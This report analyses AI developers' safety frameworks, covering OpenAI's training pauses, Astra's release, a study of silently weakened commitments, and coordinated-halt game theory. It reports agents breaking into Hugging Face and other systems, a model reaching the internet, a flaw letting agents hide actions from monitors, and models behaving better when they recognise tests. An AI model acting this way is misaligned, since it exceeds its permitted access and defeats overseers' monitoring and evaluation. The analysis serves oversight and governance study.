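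OpenAI specified when its teams should pause an activity, but not who may restart it or what they must show first. The rule also depends on monitors that the agents can't evade. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026 and found several new weaknesses. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, BNN Bloomberg reported in October. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

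OpenAI has since begun to replace the human decision with an automatic one. In guidelines of 28 September, it proposed that training should pause by itself if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. This is stronger than the August rule because it doesn't rely on anyone choosing to stop, but weaker in that acknowledging an alert is much easier than proving it false. The two rules would work best together.

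OpenAI had gone further by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. Work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, and OpenAI can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). At the Navier–Stokes rate, agents would write about 14 million tokens in that time.

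An automatic stop gives OpenAI a modest ability to commit in advance. When the alarm goes off, work halts without anyone having to overcome the wish to continue, and restarting it takes a deliberate step. But OpenAI can restart the work or reprogram the stop whenever it likes, so the stop can bind the company for only minutes or hours, while pressure from rivals and investors lasts for months.

### How Astra came to be released

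On 1 September, 25 days after saying it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The model was on sale within weeks as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI had strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. The model scored 100% on a test of whether it could turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

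OpenAI based its case for release on the safeguards. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. The company added monitors that can stop suspicious activity while customers use the model, and at first offered the most advanced security work only to a small group of testers. It also built tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and tempting targets nearby. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

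These are large improvements, but OpenAI had not published a pass mark in advance, so it is hard to say whether a refusal rate of 85% would have delayed the release or whether 91.5% was simply the rate when the company was ready to launch. Astra's perfect record in the test with tempting targets may also overstate how well it behaves outside tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In its September guidelines, OpenAI tells researchers to look for this.

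Astra was the first model at the highest danger level, which in practice delayed it by a few weeks. A more favourable explanation for the speed is that OpenAI did not start from nothing in August. It had been strengthening its protections against hacking with every release since February, when it first treated a model as High in this area. The release was also consistent with version 2 of the framework, under which a Critical model may go on sale if its safeguards are sufficient. Under the 2023 version, Astra would have needed a score of "medium" or lower with its safeguards on. It might have achieved that, but the company would have had to show a score.

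### Which halts the framework required

If no rule required a halt, the company must have chosen it, which points to prudence more than to commitment.

| What stopped | When | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | From the July incident, ending item by item | No, OpenAI had not rated any model Critical |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, between the July incident and 18 August | Mostly not |
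| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August, ending item by item | Yes, and perhaps a wider halt |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold by 18 August, restarted 28 August | Probably, as it was for future versions of Astra |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models | After 20 September, until 1 October | Not explicitly |

The framework has no rule for halting after an accident. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it promises only to check the information and "review the sufficiency" of the safeguards. The company did more than the framework required when it stopped work after the Hugging Face incident. It is less clear whether it also did so in September. By then OpenAI had a Critical model, so it needed adequate safeguards during development, and a training environment that lets a model onto the internet probably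 doesn't meet that standard. But the framework did not require OpenAI to stop all training of its most capable models.

The August finding about Astra is the real test of the pause clause, and people can reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI complied. On a strict reading, the clause required OpenAI to stop developing Astra altogether until it had specified a Critical standard. Instead, OpenAI stopped the work that fell short of its new security requirements and continued some Astra training and testing.

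OpenAI could defend this in two ways. The clause applies to models that have reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had so far found only that Astra might have. The company could also argue that the new security requirements were the standard, so any work that met them could continue. Both arguments are plausible, but the second would be more convincing if the framework contained the standard. Version 2 describes safeguards for High models and leaves those for Critical models to be written later.

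The company deserves credit for acting on an uncertain result. It announced its doubts within a day and paused some of the work, when it could have kept testing Astra for weeks before reaching a conclusion without anyone outside knowing. That is close to what Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required, and better than following a rule that applies only after a developer is sure.

### Prudence, commitment and the date of resumption

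OpenAI also had strong selfish reasons to stop. Its models had broken into other companies' systems and into parts of its own. BNN Bloomberg reported that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position faces angry customers, possible lawsuits and the risk of a worse incident, so it would probably want to stop even if it had never published a framework.

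*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says pausing the training and testing of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage. Other models used most of the computing that Astra gave up in August, so some of the loss was smaller than it looks, but OpenAI did lose time. Its posts give no sign that a rule stopped leaders who wanted to continue in July or September, so the halts look mainly like prudence.

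A developer's commitment is easier to judge by when it resumes training. Suppose two more weeks of training are worth 50 to a developer, and another break-out would cause losses of 300 to the developer and 700 to outsiders. If the developer counts only its own losses, it will want to resume once the chance of a break-out is below 50/300, or about 17%. If it counted everyone's losses, it would wait until the chance was below 50/1,000, or 5%.

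Just after an incident, the developer may put the chance at 30%, so it stops willingly. The chance then falls as engineers fix the flaws. Once it drops below 17%, the developer wants to restart, and only a promise can keep it waiting until the chance reaches 5%. An observer who saw only the halt would learn very little about whether the developer could keep such a promise.

OpenAI has told outsiders little about how it decided to resume training. It described in general terms what it was waiting for, such as more evidence of alignment, which means that a model behaves as its developers intend and accepts their oversight. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. When it restarted the largest run on 28 August, it said the new safety and security requirements were in place. It has not said which of its leaders approved the restart. Under the framework, the leaders responsible for the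 company's growth also had the authority to decide, and no outsider had to agree.

The September incident came 23 days after that restart. It shows that the company's new controls, which it had designed partly to keep risky work off the internet, still had a gap. It doesn't prove that OpenAI resumed too early, because it is unclear whether the model that reached the internet was related to the restarted run. OpenAI's willingness to stop again counts in its favour, since it had already lost weeks over the summer and a second pause would have been harder to accept than the first.

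Critics have also questioned whether OpenAI still has the right people to make these judgements. The 2023 framework assigned a dedicated preparedness team to test for dangerous abilities and report on them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July, the month of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, the company reorganised its main group of threshold experts just before it needed them most. The August finding shows at least that someone at OpenAI was still testing for Critical abilities and could get the company to act quickly on a result.

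### New criteria, but no new framework

OpenAI came closest to publishing conditions for resuming training during the September pause, when it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run with their most advanced models. Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case, the kind of detailed, evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power companies use to show that a system is acceptably safe.

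卜 describes how the process is meant to work. The training team explains how it has dealt with the model's behaviour, the security of its environment and the monitoring. A colleague then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the team has to answer it. Senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that relies on that case.

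Giving each reviewer a veto could make OpenAI considerably more likely to stop a dangerous run. If each of three reviewers has an even chance of objecting to such a run, and they decide independently, at least one will object 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a single decision-maker. Vetoes would also block more safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of them, the three together will block about 27%. The assumption of independence is weak, because all the reviewers work for OpenAI and feel the same pressure from its rivals. The company tries to offset this pressure by making the managers in charge of a run responsible for its safety case, including in their performance reviews, as 凤凰网 reports.

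OpenAI presented this as guidance it was still putting into practice and expected to change. Training resumed three days later. BNN Bloomberg's account of the resumption mentions the new security and the break-out tests but not a safety case, a dissenting report or a vote by people with a veto. OpenAI may have used some of these privately.

OpenAI had promised on 18 August to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover these safeguards, and in late September it was still working on a framework to codify the new practices. No new version appears to have come out by early December. The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, is a separate document that explains how the company's practices fit new laws. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before it did so. This is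 the clearest difference between what OpenAI wrote and what it did, although the company had stated an expectation, not a firm promise.

The delay matters most for research agents. The halt clause for self-improvement is still in force, but version 2 contains no Critical standard for that ability. If an OpenAI model became a superhuman researcher, the company would have to stop developing the model until it had specified that standard, and OpenAI alone would decide whether it had already done so.

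## How often twelve companies have rewritten their frameworks

Anthropic has revised its safety framework eight times since 2023, and OpenAI has revised its once. Ten other companies have published similar documents, and their revision histories help show whether the loosening at Anthropic and OpenAI is unusual. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute compared successive versions of these frameworks, commitment by commitment, to see whether companies' promises weaken over time and whether the companies tell their readers.

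### How the comparison worked

Zhu gathered 43 framework texts, of which 31 are separate versions and the rest are translations or replacement copies. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia have each published only one version. The other seven companies have made 19 revisions between them, and Zhu traced 12 of them in detail. Most of the rest are Anthropic's, and for each of those it published a redline, a copy of the new text with every change marked.

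In this study, a commitment is any statement of what a company does, will do or may do. Zhu compared each version of a framework with the next and labelled each commitment retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added, which produced 710 entries. A relocated commitment now appears only in another document or in a list of recommendations that don't bind the company. Changes count only if they are material, meaning they alter a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how firmly the company binds itself, what it discloses or what happens next. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't. Zhu also labelled a commitment weakened if the company tightened it in one way and loosened it in another.

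Zhu then read what each company had published about the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. A change is announced if a reader would learn from this account that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the company named the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without explaining how it had changed. It is silent if the company didn't mention it at all. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader can't identify from the company's account, and Zhu calculates it in two ways:

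strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

For example, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made 32 material changes when it published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025. It announced 8 of them, partially announced 11 and did not mention 13. The strict rate is therefore 24/32, or 75%, and the lenient rate is 13/32, or 41%.

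### Three in four changed commitments lost force

Across the 12 revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments. They weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these (75%), which is roughly four in ten of the about 540 commitments in the earlier versions.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
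| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, first to second version (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first to second version (2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, first to second version (2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
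| xAI, four revisions (2025–2026) | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

The 75% excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. With these included, slightly fewer than half of all material changes weakened a framework. Zhu also treats every commitment equally, so Anthropic's removal of its promise to delete a dangerous model's weights counts as much as Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six.

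The traced revisions may also be larger than the others. Zhu checked this by tracing one redlined revision, Anthropic's April 2026 change from version 3.0 to 3.1. Of 61 commitments, Anthropic kept 56 unchanged, weakened four and added one.

OpenAI's single revision was among the most one-sided, loosening 30 of the 32 existing commitments it changed. In 2023 the company had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. In 2025 it kept only an option to use outside testers. The company did not mention this change in its twelve-item list of changes.

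Zhu also finds that Anthropic had softened its pause clause well before removing it. Under version 1.0, the company would pause if it couldn't meet its safety requirements. Under version 2.0, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it couldn't put the level-3 safeguards in place at once, and two executives could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Anthropic did not mention this change in its account of the revision. The clause still had some force until Anthropic removed it.

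### Google DeepMind's missing "2x"

In February 2025, Google DeepMind set a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model would reach this threshold if its use had led, or could lead, to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Seven months later the company dropped the number and replaced the dates with "historical rates". It also dropped the words about what a model could do, so the threshold applied only after the acceleration had happened. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had "sharpened" its definitions.

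The "2x" was only an example, so Google DeepMind had never strictly bound itself to it, but it gave outsiders a number to measure against. When METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, readers could compare that with Anthropic's threshold of 2. Given a similar estimate for Google DeepMind, they would have to guess whether 1.9 was "substantial" and which years to use as the baseline.

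*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) had already noted this change. The paper scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The paper also found that Google DeepMind had loosened other parts of the same version. The company had previously written that it "will" update its safety arguments through further testing, but now wrote that it "may" do so if it thought this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils that would review its decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". Removing the names makes a broken promise harder to detect, because nobody outside the company knows which group should have met.

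### xAI's unexplained revisions

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has published five versions of its framework and no explanation of any revision. It made 88 material changes, and 43 of them weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework. In February, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In August, it said only that it "may" give such experts uncensored copies of its publications. It also changed its promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency to something it "may" do.

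xAI did set a numerical limit for releasing a model, which few companies have done. The model had to be dishonest in fewer than half of its answers on MASK, a test of honesty. That is a low bar, but anyone with access to the model could check it. In June 2026, xAI replaced this limit with a general statement that it decides whether each risk is acceptable.

xAI published no accounts of its changes, so Zhu had nothing to compare them with and left them out of the silent revision rates. The headline figures on disclosure therefore exclude the company that explained its changes least.

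### Revisions that mostly strengthened a framework

Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven. The company introduced a lower set of thresholds that trigger action before a risk becomes severe, and raised its security standard to cover insiders and well-funded criminal groups. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI called the new version a "meaningful improvement", but pointed out that it doesn't specify who can block a release. Google DeepMind fully announced eight of the ten changes that strengthened its framework and none of the six that weakened it.

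Meta also strengthened slightly more commitments (13) than it weakened (11), and it added 57. One of the weakened commitments covers models that reach the company's "high" risk level. The first version barred the release of such models. The second allows release if safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate" and Meta has strong evidence that they can withstand attack. This may be the most important change in the document, and Meta stated it plainly in its list of changes. Its practical effect may be smaller than it sounds, because the first version also called for reducing the risk to moderate.

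Meta was less open about an earlier change. In March 2025 it replaced the file for version 1.1 with a different text under the same version number. The new text dropped models that match the most advanced existing ones and covered only those that exceed them. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced in this way, but only Meta's contained material changes.

### What the companies left out of their accounts

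Eight of the traced revisions came with an account of what changed. On a strict reading, a reader couldn't identify 252 of the 392 material changes (64%) from those accounts. On a lenient reading, the figure is 118 (30%). If xAI's 88 changes are added and all counted as unidentifiable, the rates rise to 71% and 43%.

Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, but readers still couldn't identify 58 of its 86 changes on the strict reading. Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped the pause clause, but didn't say that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Readers tended to identify a larger share of changes when the explanation had more separate items, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. On the strict reading, the share they couldn't identify was 60% in the three revisions before California began requiring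 large developers to justify their revisions in January 2026, and 67% in the five after.

Companies were also less open about loosening a commitment than about tightening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the difference almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings silent and 30% of strengthenings. So companies mentioned weakened commitments about as often as strengthened ones, but described them more vaguely. Zhu doesn't conclude that the companies meant to mislead, because the people who write these accounts may be more eager to describe new measures.

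### How far to trust the figures

Language models did most of the labelling. A version of Claude labelled all 710 entries, and Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually. The same model labelled the entries three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 on which any of the runs disagreed. Fresh copies of the model labelled those 249 again without seeing the earlier labels, and two other Claude models labelled a sample of 50.

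Zhu, the only person who took part, wrote the coding rules, settled the disagreements and had a hypothesis about the result. The models' agreement therefore shows that the rules give consistent answers, but not that another person would have chosen the same rules or read them the same way. Anthropic, one of the companies under study, makes all the models that did the checking.

The finding about weakening is more reliable than the finding about unannounced changes. The two other models' labels for the kind of change agreed with the final labels at 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For whether the company had announced the change, agreement was about 0.6, below the 0.667 usually required for even a tentative conclusion. Zhu's re-examination lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but lowered the lenient rate from 53% to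 30%. The 30% depends heavily on how much detail counts as a mention.

By contrast, the share of weakened commitments stays between 67% and 78% whichever company Zhu leaves out, and is 70% without the changes that moved in both directions. Stelling and colleagues provide some human confirmation, since they also found weakening in the two revisions they compared. But they picked examples instead of counting every change, and Zhu used several of those examples to set the coding rules.

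### Framework revisions and the length of a run

Zhu's list dates every version, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish dated lists of their own. These dates show how long a version lasts before the company replaces it, and that time can be compared with the 88 hours of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort.

| Company | Revisions | Average days between versions | 88-hour runs that would fit in that time |
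|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 4 | 126 | 34 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 128 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 233 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 358 | 98 |
| Meta | 1 | 428 | 117 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 484 | 132 |
| Naver | 1 | 750 | 205 |

These averages make revision look more frequent than it is, because they leave out the time since each company's latest version and the five companies that have never revised. From their first versions to early September 2026, when Zhu completed the coding rules, the twelve companies averaged about one revision per company every 15 months.

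Anthropic now revises its framework more often. The first version lasted 392 days, while the four revisions since February 2026 came 27 to 43 days apart. Even the shortest of those gaps is more than seven times as long as the 88-hour Navier–Stokes effort. If Anthropic's revisions fell at random at their overall average pace, the chance of one occurring would be about 3% during an 88-hour run and about 50% during a three-month training run.

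Revisions aren't randomly timed. Anthropic loosened its security standard eight days before it released the first model that had to meet it. A company can bring a revision forward when a rule is about to burden it. It may have time to do this during a training run, but probably not during a run of a few days, because somebody has to draft the new text and senior people have to approve it. A published revision would also draw attention to the run.

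### Waivers leave the text unchanged

A developer that wants a run to continue can waive the rule, allowing one exception without changing the rule itself. This is quicker than rewriting the rule, since a waiver takes one message, and nobody outside the company needs to see it. Suppose a lab has promised to stop an agent on day 22, and on that day a manager gives it five more days. The text of the lab's policy doesn't change, so a researcher who later compared versions from before and after the waiver would label the commitment "retained".

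Some frameworks contain waivers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a level of security for each threshold, but the company may use a different level if it judges that level "adequate". It may also skip an assessment before a limited release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable. At the threshold for AI research, safeguards on use apply inside Google only if the use is "high-risk". A team running a research agent in-house could therefore avoid these safeguards by deciding that its work is not high-risk.

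Many companies wouldn't need a waiver. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks describe a pause in terms such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", so a company that considers pausing and then continues has complied with its framework.

OpenAI's July 2026 incident shows how little you can learn about a particular run from a company's framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist later explained that the company wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. This wasn't necessarily a waiver, since OpenAI didn't yet require monitoring for every such run. But its framework hadn't changed for more than a year, and nobody could have discovered the gap by reading it.

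Companies sometimes report their own lapses, as Anthropic did when it finished a round of tests three days late. Anthropic also has a procedure for staff to report breaches of its policy, but if the company uses a waiver that the policy permits, staff may have no breach to report.

No public data show how often developers waive limits on their agents. Waivers may be more common than rewrites, because when a run lasts only days, a waiver is faster, costs less and is easier to keep secret. If so, Zhu's counts understate how often companies depart from their rules, and by more for research agents than for training runs.

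### Learning or weak commitment

Frequent revision doesn't by itself show that a company can't keep a promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may update their policies as their understanding of the risks improves, and Google DeepMind writes that it expects its framework "to evolve substantially". OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework after the Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra, and it would have been careless to leave the rules alone after learning so much. The Next Web reports that outside organisations will take part in the rewrite.

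Companies that rarely revise their frameworks aren't necessarily committed to them either. OpenAI has revised its framework once in three years, but loosened nearly everything it changed. The five companies with a single version may be keeping their promises, or may have stopped thinking about them.

The direction of the changes is more informative. If companies were only correcting honest mistakes, some of the original rules should have been too strict and others too lax. About half the revisions should then lean towards loosening. In Zhu's data, nine of the twelve did. With even odds, nine or more would do so about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Companies also wrote their first frameworks with little experience and may have promised more testing than anyone could do well, in which case correcting honest mistakes would mostly mean loosening. Anthropic's experience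 with testing every three months fits this explanation.

A company's replacement for an old rule can help show whether the company had learned that the old rule was wrong. Naver, a South Korean internet company, dropped its plan to test models every three months or after a sixfold improvement and replaced it with assessments before and after each launch, which could be a better rule. Google DeepMind removed "2x" without substituting another measure, and xAI replaced its honesty limit with its own judgement. If these two companies had learned that their old numbers were wrong, they would probably have given new ones, or at least explained why no number would work.

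The timing of a change is also a clue, but Zhu's dates help little without records of how close each company's models were to its thresholds. A company could provide this evidence by stating, with each revision, whether its current models would have passed under the old rule. It could also apply looser rules only to models it hasn't begun to train, so that a revision could never allow a training run to continue when the old rule would have stopped it.

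Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* already preserves the original wording and target date of each safety goal that the company has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so, with a target date of January 2027. It recorded the goal as complete in October. If it had missed the date or lowered the standard, readers could have compared the result with the original promise.

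A similar record for research agents would list every run that reached its limit, who allowed it to continue, for how long and with what result. In the earlier example, the lab stops when it thinks a problem has a 20% chance of being solvable. If that limit is right, about 8% of five-day extensions should produce a solution. If 30% did, the managers who granted them would have known something the rule missed, but if only 8% did, they were spending money on runs the lab had been right to end. For a limit set for safety, the record would also have to include the alarms that staff dismissed and how many proved real.

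## Promises to slow down if rivals do

A developer that ends every run on time can fall behind a rival that doesn't, and the public may be little safer if the rival builds the same thing a few months later. Many people who want AI development to slow down therefore want companies to slow down together. Under a conditional promise, a developer halts for as long as its rivals do. Such a promise is easier to keep than an unconditional one, but the developer needs a way to check whether its rivals have stopped.

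### A race between two developers

Suppose a developer and its rival each decide whether to halt a risky line of work. In each pair of numbers, the first is how much the developer values the outcome and the second is how much the rival does.

| | Rival halts | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The developer gains a point by continuing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival halts, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

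An unconditional promise to halt leaves the developer worse off, because the rival can continue and get 4 while the developer gets 0. The risky work also goes on. If the developer promises to halt only while the rival does, the rival gets 3 by halting and 1 by openly continuing, so it has a reason to halt. The developer will also find this promise easier to keep, because it never has to stay halted while a rival openly continues.

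Secret cheating is still tempting. Suppose one developer continues in secret, and the other finds out with probability q and resumes its own work, early enough to bring the cheat's payoff down from 4 to 1. On average, cheating then yields

4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q

Halting honestly yields 3, so the halt holds if q is at least one third. The required chance rises with the value of continuing alone. If that value were 10, perhaps because the winner could take most of the market, cheating would yield 10 − 9q, and q would have to be at least 78%.

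The developer doesn't need to trust its rival very much. If it halts and the rival cheats, its payoff is 1 if it detects the cheating and 0 if it doesn't, which averages to q, the chance of detection. When q is one third, halting beats an open race as long as the developer thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the rival is honest. Halting is harder to justify with more rivals. If each of four rivals has an 80% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all four do is only 41%.

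*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of such races. Each team chooses a safety level s, the probability that its AI will cause no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so a team with skill c scores c − s, and the highest score wins the race. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

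Suppose the teams know each other's skill and the leader, whose safety level is s, is ahead by Δ (delta). The trailing team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore does better by cutting safety whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader must keep s no higher than Δ/e to stay ahead. With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5, it can take every precaution.

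Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger. So can information, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind knows it must cut corners. Companies in a joint halt need to know whether their rivals have stopped, but by this reasoning it may be better if they don't know how capable those rivals are. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) later showed in *To Regulate or Not* that the length of the race also matters. If a team can reach a dominant position quickly, the teams that ignore safety are bound to win.

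### What the competitor clauses allow

A competitor clause is a sentence in a safety framework that makes the developer's duties depend on what its rivals do. When Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, it added an appendix with three such clauses:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses when Anthropic stops believing that it has "a significant lead".
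- If Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but "will not necessarily delay" anything.

"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for AI-accelerated research, which Anthropic said in November had been met. But the company is unlikely to have the clear lead that the first clause requires. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart".

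The promise to delay when far ahead is also the easiest of the three to keep, because in Armstrong's model a leader with a large enough lead takes every precaution anyway. The promise to match careful rivals is harder to keep, because Anthropic would give up a chance to overtake them. Neither promise covers the most likely danger, a careless rival close behind, since Anthropic has no duty to delay if even one such rival exists.

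OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguard requirements in response to a competitor. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that capability. It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's summary for the public, mentions only rivals that release such a system, but the framework also covers rivals that develop one without releasing it.

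The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's is weak. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of attacks and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stopped only 51% and still meet the requirement. Any stricter limit has to come from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI judges whether that condition is met. A less visible part of the framework could also let OpenAI accept weaker safeguards because of rivals. When OpenAI's advisers assess whether safeguards are good enough for a release, they consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't attach the competitor clause's conditions to this part of the assessment.

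Google DeepMind took a looser approach in the February 2025 version of its framework. It wrote that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

| | Can it do less if rivals do less? | What happens if the evidence is unclear? | Who judges the rivals? |
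|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes, it has no duty to delay if a close rival is careless | It has no duty to delay | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, but it must remain more protective than the rival and announce the change | Its usual requirements stay in force | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Yes, and the clause sets no minimum | The clause doesn't specify | Google DeepMind |

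How the policies treat unclear evidence may matter most, because companies know little about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its clauses applies and will have to use its "best judgment". When the evidence is unclear, its rules favour continuing, while OpenAI's clause favours keeping the safeguards. But if Anthropic relies on rivals' behaviour to justify a high level of risk, its risk report must compare its models and protections with theirs, giving readers a comparison they can check.

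None of the clauses obliges a developer to stop because one rival has stopped. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work, days after Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause. Anthropic argued that the safeguards described in its 186-page report were enough. It may have been right, since the two companies had different models and security, but OpenAI's pause did not oblige its closest competitor to do the same.

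### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic set out the case for a joint halt (reported by Quartz, 2026). The company argued that a pause by one laboratory would do little except change who leads the field. A credible slowdown would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

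The *Pacing the Frontier* statement followed in July. Its 1,386 signatories ask only that the US government "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement does not commit the signatories or their employers to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

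In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could potentially coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other laboratories, but he acknowledged that rivals might refuse (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, citing a Bloomberg report). He did not commit OpenAI to doing so.

Amodei went a little further that weekend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

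1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which it has since begun to carry out. The White House accord later encouraged the same step across the industry. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the essay within hours (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*), but agreeing didn't require them to slow anything down.

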